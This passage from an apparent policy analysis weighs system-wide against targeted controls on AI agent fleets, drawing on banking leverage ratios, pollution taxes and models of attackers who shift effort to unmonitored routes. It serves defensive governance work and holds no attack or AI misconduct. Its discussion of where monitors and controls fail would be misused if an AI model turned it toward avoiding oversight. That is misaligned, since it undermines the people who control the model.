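The hardest number to estimate is r, the share of losses that comes from flagged tasks. Suppose the system causes seven serious losses of equal size in a year, and five come from flagged tasks. The best estimate of r is 71%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 96%, so the company can't tell which choice is better. Even if every loss came from a flagged task, the company would need 12 losses, or almost two years of data at this rate, to be 95% confident that r was above 76%. Current methods for tracing failures also often identify the wrong agent, so the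 company may count some losses in the wrong group.

This uncertainty favours controlling everything. If the company does so when it should have targeted, it loses at most $1.9 million compared with the better choice, whereas the opposite mistake can lose it up to $6.1 million, because the flagged tasks may contain no harm. A company that can put a probability on each value of r should use the average, since the net benefit of targeting increases linearly with r. If r is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9, the average is 0.7, and the company should control everything.

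A value of r that was accurate last year may also be too high once the company starts to target specific tasks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a theoretical study by two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, models an attacker who divides a fixed amount of effort between a route the defender can watch and one it can't. In the study's illustration, the attacker puts 14% of the effort into the unwatched route when the defender spends nothing on detection and more than 99% when it spends heavily, and harm through that route more than doubles. Because the total effort is fixed, the model doesn't allow for attackers giving up when an attack becomes difficult, as real ones may. But a company that fears deliberate misuse should expect some of it to move to tasks that nobody has flagged.

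Uncertainty about H matters most for severe harm. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 billion, and experts can't agree whether its yearly chance is one in 10,000 or one in 100. The expected harm is then either $1 million or $100 million a year. Controlling every task isn't worthwhile at the lower figure, but at the higher one, targeting is better only if r is above about 0.98. If both figures are equally likely, the average is $50.5 million and r still has to be above 0.95, so the higher estimate largely determines the decision.

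### Weaker controls for everything

So far, the company has used the same control in both cases. In practice, a control that has to cover every task is often weaker, because a human expert can examine 50,000 tasks much more easily than a million. If the system-wide control prevents a fraction eₛ at a cost of cₛ per task, and the targeted one prevents eₜ at cₜ, controlling everything is better when

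(eₛ − r eₜ)H > (cₛ − f cₜ)N

If the system-wide control prevents only 50% of the harm but still costs $2 per task, targeting is the better choice when r is above 0.39 instead of 0.76. If the weaker control also costs only 50 cents, that threshold rises to about 0.58. A company should therefore compare the controls it could use. Assuming that a quick automatic check works as well as a careful review would lead it to favour the fallback too often.

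### Simple limits in banking

Bank regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Banks need capital, mostly shareholders' money, to absorb losses. Under risk-weighted rules, the required amount depends on how risky the bank's assets appear, so a safe government bond requires less capital than a business loan. The leverage ratio is the bank's capital divided by its total exposure, regardless of how risky each asset appears.

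The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, wrote in *Basel III leverage ratio framework and disclosure requirements* (2014) that many banks built up too much debt before the global financial crisis while apparently keeping strong risk-based ratios. The committee kept its risk-weighted rules but added the leverage ratio as a "backstop" to address this problem. The current text, *Leverage ratio*, requires banks to maintain a ratio of at least 3% at all times.

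Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets and the risk-weighted rule requires capital of 6% of their weighted value. If the bank's models give the assets an average weight of 60%, the rule requires $3.6 billion, which is more than the $3 billion required by the leverage ratio. If the models lower the average weight to 20%, the risk-weighted rule requires only $1.2 billion, but the bank must still hold $3 billion to meet the leverage ratio. The leverage ratio therefore sets the requirement when the models rate the assets as unusually safe, which is also when an error in the models would do the most damage. A system-wide control on AI gives similar protection against errors in the company's flags.

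In *The dog and the frisbee*, a Bank of England speech, Haldane and Madouros (2012) compared how well risk-weighted capital ratios and leverage ratios had predicted bank failure in the crisis. Of about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets, 37 failed or needed government intervention. The failed banks' risk-weighted ratios were not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were significantly lower, by an average of 1.2 percentage points.

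Haldane and Madouros argue that simple rules do better when data is scarce and the world is complicated. A large bank's risk calculations can involve millions of estimated numbers, often based on less than one full cycle of boom and crisis. A model with so many numbers can mistake accidents in past data for patterns, and then predict badly. When they estimated a five-factor model of bank failure from random samples of 100 American banks, it predicted failures among other banks less accurately than assuming the average failure rate. With samples of 1,000 banks, it was more accurate than the average but less accurate than a single measure of the banks' liquid assets.

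However, a simple limit sometimes predicts worse than a complex one. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure well and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggest that small banks may have simpler risks that are easier to measure, or that American banks, which already had to meet a leverage ratio, may have responded by buying riskier assets, which the ratio doesn't detect. If the second explanation is right, a measure that predicted failure well when nobody had to meet it might predict less well once banks are required to meet it.

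Limits on AI would probably have this problem too. If a company limits the number of payments its agents can make, staff may combine several invoices into one large payment, which puts more money at risk in each payment. Haldane and Madouros recommend giving the two ratios more equal status, since a bank that takes bigger risks to get around one will be limited by the other. A company could similarly combine a limit on the number of payments with closer checks on large ones.

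Simple limits are also easier for outsiders to verify. Anyone with a bank's accounts can calculate something close to its leverage ratio, but more than half of investors in a 2012 survey neither understood nor trusted banks' risk weights. An auditor can test a network block by trying to open a forbidden connection. To test a company's flags, the auditor would need to know how much harm came from the unflagged tasks.

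The comparison between banks and AI has two important limits. Nagaraj and Lee point out that capital lets a bank survive a loss because money can replace money, but no reserve can undo an irreversible harm. A system-wide control on AI therefore has to prevent such harm. AI actions also lack the common unit that bank assets have, since a million routine emails may be less dangerous than one message containing a password.

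Even in banking, the right limit was hard to set. Haldane and Madouros calculate that the largest banks would have needed a ratio above 7% to guard against failure in the crisis, and that about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms. Regulators chose 3%, which is lower than both. AI developers have no comparable set of failures from which to calculate a limit, so they could easily choose the right kind of control but make it too weak.

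### Charging everyone for the total

A river may carry fertiliser from fifty farms. A regulator can measure the pollution in the water but can't tell how much came from each farm, partly because the amount also depends on the weather. In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, Segerson (1985) proposes charging each farm according to the pollution in the whole river. Karp calls this an "ambient tax".

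If x is the measured pollution and x̄ is the target, farm i pays

Tᵢ = tᵢ(x − x̄) + kᵢ when x is above the target

Tᵢ = tᵢ(x − x̄) otherwise

The rate tᵢ applies to every unit of pollution above the target, and kᵢ is a fixed penalty for exceeding it. When pollution is below the target, the first term is negative, so the farm receives a payment. The regulator can use the rate alone, the penalty alone or both.

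Unusually, each farm pays for all the damage rather than a share of it. Suppose each kilogram of pollution does £10 of damage, and one farm could prevent £1,000 of damage by spending £400 to keep 100 kilograms out of the river. If the fifty farms split the bill, that farm would save only £20 and would have no reason to act. If each farm pays the full £10 for every kilogram in the river, it saves £1,000 and gains by acting. The regulator doesn't have to inspect the farm or tell it which method to use.

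The total payments can be far larger than the damage. Pollution 1,000 kilograms over the target does £10,000 of extra damage, but the fifty farms pay £500,000 between them. Segerson accepts this because the payments need not equal the damage. A farm may also have to pay because of heavy rain or its neighbours' behaviour. The regulator still needs to know a good deal, including what it would cost each farm to pollute less and how each farm's efforts would affect the river.

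The idea fits best inside a single company. If several teams run purchasing agents on one account, the company could charge each team's budget for the whole fleet's losses above a target. It wouldn't have to work out how much of the loss each team caused, and each team would have a reason to improve its own instructions and checks. The charge should depend on data the teams can't influence, such as bank records, because teams charged for incidents they report themselves would have a reason to report fewer.

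Charges are much less suitable for catastrophes. The regulator can set the next bill after measuring the river, but a company can't wait for a catastrophe to set its charges, and the teams could never pay for the damage. Charges also affect the agents only indirectly, through the people who manage them. For severe harm, a company needs controls that limit what the agents can do.

### Why companies may choose too little protection

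A company that chooses its own controls has reason to count only the harm it would suffer itself. Nagaraj and Lee examine firms where a break-in at one can spread to others. Each firm chooses how much to spend on prevention, and each further improvement costs more than the last. The firm considers attacks that could come back to it through the network, but not the harm it passes on to others.

For example, suppose a firm's agents supply data to ten other firms, and each of them takes on 12% of any risk the supplier fails to prevent. Together, the ten firms take on 1.2 times as much risk as the supplier keeps, so the whole group gains 2.2 times as much from the supplier's prevention as the supplier does. In the model, the best level of prevention for the group is also 2.2 times the level the supplier would choose. A firm with no connections would choose the right level by itself.

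Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should require a minimum level of prevention. Persuading firms to coordinate voluntarily wouldn't be enough, because each firm's best choice in the model doesn't depend on what the others do. In a simulation of 200 firms, each linked to an average of six others, the required minimum reduced expected harm by 39.1%. This figure comes from invented parameters and excludes the extra spending on prevention.

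Nagaraj and Lee would scale the proposed minimum to how far a firm's failures can spread, so a supplier to many others would have to do more than an isolated firm of the same size. The regulator would therefore need to know how the firms are connected. Finding this out is still easier than tracing harm to particular tasks, because contracts and network records show many of the connections. A uniform rule would be simpler, but it would require too much of isolated firms and too little of the most connected ones.

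The argument for system-wide controls is strongest for companies that supply AI models to many others. Nagaraj and Lee note that no regulatory system yet designates such a company as a critical supplier to the financial sector, even though one faulty model could affect many banks at once.

### Objections to the fallback

*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) argues that regulation should focus on a deployed system and its application. When a system has a specific purpose, such as planning deliveries, engineers can identify its hazards, estimate how serious they are and decide how reliable each part needs to be. A control that ignores the purpose may be too strict for one use and too weak for another.

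This is a good reason to use targeted controls wherever the purpose is known, but a weaker reason to reject all system-wide controls. Bloomfield and Rushby also want regulators to encourage or require external monitoring, partitions between parts of a system and fail-safe mechanisms, which can protect a system even when nobody has listed every hazard. They mainly object to attempts to make the AI model itself trustworthy, and a network gate or spending limit doesn't depend on the model being trustworthy. They also recognise that general-purpose assistants may do almost any task that a person can do at a computer, and that correct results are hard to specify. Targeted controls alone will leave gaps in such a system.

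A more practical objection is that controlling every task may prevent too much useful work. Suppose one task in 100 needs internet access and is worth $500. Blocking the internet for all tasks loses an average of $5 per task. If the block also costs $2 per task to operate, the total cost is $7 per task, and targeting is the better policy in the earlier example whenever r is above 0.17. A company that counted only the $2 would choose the wrong policy for most values of r.

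The company can reduce this loss by choosing controls that rarely interfere with most tasks. A spending limit set well above normal activity rarely stops a task, and a stored copy of web pages may be enough for many research tasks. Sometimes no such control exists, as when the work depends on live access to unfamiliar websites. If the possible harm is also small, the company should target its controls or accept the risk.

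Staff who lose useful work will ask for exceptions, mostly for tasks that need money, outside connections or special permissions. These tasks are likely to be riskier than average. If a company exempts 10% of its tasks and they account for 40% of the harm, a control that used to prevent 80% of the total harm now prevents only 48%. Simple rules also tend to become complicated as people add exceptions and refinements. According to Haldane and Madouros, the first Basel agreement was 30 pages long and the third was 616.

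It is better to allow some exceptions than to ban them all, because a total ban would be hard to maintain and sometimes harmful. Each exception should have an owner, an expiry date, and another control to replace the one it waives. For example, a research team could use the live internet for two weeks if its agents had no passwords and a person approved anything they sent. The company should also limit the total number of exceptions.

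Relying on a few controls can also create a single point of failure. McDermid and colleagues mention a jet engine that breaks apart and cuts the aircraft's power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. A faulty gate could similarly remove protection from every task that depends on it. A shared gate may also attract attackers. In Nagaraj and Lee's illustration, an attacker seeking profit prefers a shared model to an isolated target once about 36 agents depend on the model, while an attacker who mainly wants to cause damage prefers it once five do. These numbers depend on invented costs, but the same reasoning applies to a shared gate.

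A company should therefore combine different kinds of controls, such as a network gate, a spending limit enforced by the bank and a separate power to withdraw the agents' credentials. If a control breaks down, the activity it governs should stop, unless stopping would be dangerous. These precautions reduce the problem but don't remove it, because one administrator's account may still be able to switch off all three controls.

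The last objection is that a company may stop looking for causes once a system-wide control has made the problem less urgent. The control also removes some of the evidence, because investigators can't observe how agents would have behaved without it. A fault may then remain for years and cause harm when somebody lifts the control.

Segerson and Wu (2006) consider a voluntary approach to pollution control in which the regulator threatens to tax total pollution. Whether the threat reliably leads polluters to the cheapest solution depends on the design of the tax, including whether the regulator can apply it retroactively. A company could similarly tell its teams that a fleet-wide restriction will begin if losses pass a certain level, which would give them a reason to find and repair faults early. But a threat is useful only when the company can tolerate some losses first. For severe harm, the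 restriction should already be in place, and teams that find a cause should be rewarded with permission to relax it.

### A floor with targeted additions

A company can combine the two approaches by applying a light control to every task and adding stronger controls to the tasks it has flagged. In the earlier example, suppose the light control prevents half of the harm and costs 50 cents per task, while the strong one still prevents 80% and costs $2. If the two controls fail independently, using both prevents 90% of the harm in the flagged tasks. The table gives the net benefit in millions of dollars for three values of r.

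| Design | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong control on flagged tasks only | 1.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Light control on everything | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Strong control on everything | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Light control on everything, strong control on flagged tasks | 5.2 | 6.4 | 7.6 |

The combination beats targeting alone at every value of r. It also beats applying the strong control to everything when r is above 0.4, so the flags can be fairly poor and still be useful. When r is 0.2, the flags are too poor, and the company would do better to apply the strong control to everything.

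These results assume that the two controls miss different actions. If the strong control catches everything that the light one catches, the combination's net benefit falls to $5.9 million when r is 0.5, slightly less than the net benefit of using the strong control on everything. The combination is then the best choice only when r is between about 0.53 and 0.9. A company should therefore test the controls together before it relies on the combination's advantage in the table.

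The design also suggests how developers and deployers could divide the work. A model's developer can't foresee every use, but it can apply baseline controls, such as monitoring and access limits, to the systems it operates. A hospital or bank that deploys the model knows its intended use, so it can identify specific hazards and add controls for them. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers let application builders connect their own external checks. The deployer could then concentrate on the uses it understands, while the developer's baseline controls would protect against uses that nobody has examined.

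If the deployer runs the model on its own computers, it has to provide the baseline system-wide controls itself. Neither the deployer nor the model's developer can impose these controls on agents that belong to others.

### Which design suits which risk

Controls targeted at specific tasks are suitable on their own when the system has a narrow purpose, the losses are recoverable and the company sees enough of them to learn where they come from. For example, a tool that extracts dates from invoices may make hundreds of small mistakes a month, so the company can find out which types of invoice cause them and check those. If it chooses the wrong types at first, it can adjust after a few inexpensive errors.

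An untargeted system-wide restriction is easiest to justify for a short time after an unexplained incident. In the invented example, controlling every task costs $2 million a year, but only about $77,000 for two weeks. The expected harm may also be higher than usual until the company finds the cause. A longer restriction makes sense if the control is cheap or if the possible harm is so severe that even a small chance of it outweighs the lost work.

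For a general-purpose fleet that can spend money, contact outsiders or change important systems, a floor of system-wide controls with targeted additions is usually the best starting point. The company knows something about which tasks are dangerous, but not enough to leave the others unprotected. The floor should cover the worst outcomes, and the targeted controls can deal with the more common failures the company has learned to recognise.

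If a company can undo the harm, it can start with targeted controls and extend them if losses appear elsewhere. If it can't, it should start with a few system-wide controls, because adding them after the first loss may be too late.

Nagaraj and Lee go further, arguing that monitoring can't reduce the chance of an irreversible catastrophe at all. In their model, the chance that one occurs within T years is 1 − e^(−ΛT), where Λ is its yearly rate. At a rate of 1% a year, the chance over ten years is 9.5% however many monitors the company adds. Only removing the system's ability to cause the catastrophe lowers the rate. This conclusion follows from their assumption that no monitor can respond before the action takes effect. Some systems check an action and block it before it runs, so monitoring may help if it recognises the danger in time. The result is still a good reason not to depend on detection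 after the event, and to withhold dangerous permissions that a system doesn't need.

### When to relax the controls

When a company imposes a restriction, it should write down the conditions for lifting it, who will decide, and when they will review it. Anthropic's October 2026 ban on live internet access in its internal evaluations has no measurable test for ending it.

Under the decision rule, a company can exempt a type of task when it is confident that the control costs more than the harm it prevents. If the control prevents 80% of the harm and costs $2 per task, the expected harm without it must be below $2.50 per task. If each loss is $100,000, losses must occur in fewer than one in 40,000 tasks. The company would need about 120,000 tasks without a loss to be 95% confident of this. It should run these tasks with the control in observation mode, without blocking anything, because a clean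 record with the control in force doesn't show what would happen without it.

A trial like this suits only losses that the company would notice and could recover from. For a catastrophe costing $1 billion, the rate would have to be below one in 400 million, and the company would need about 1.2 billion tasks without a catastrophe to show that. Nobody should run that trial, since a failure would be the catastrophe. To relax a control on severe and irreversible harm, the company needs another reason to believe the tasks are safe. It might show that the agents no longer have permission to do what would cause the harm, or that another control now blocks the same action and has passed its own tests.

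The company should relax the controls for one type of task at a time. If something goes wrong, it should restore the control immediately, before it has finished investigating. It should also repeat the tests when it changes the model, the tools or the permissions. If it repairs a specific fault, it can lift the restrictions it imposed only because of that fault. The floor should stay in place for the risks the company still can't trace.
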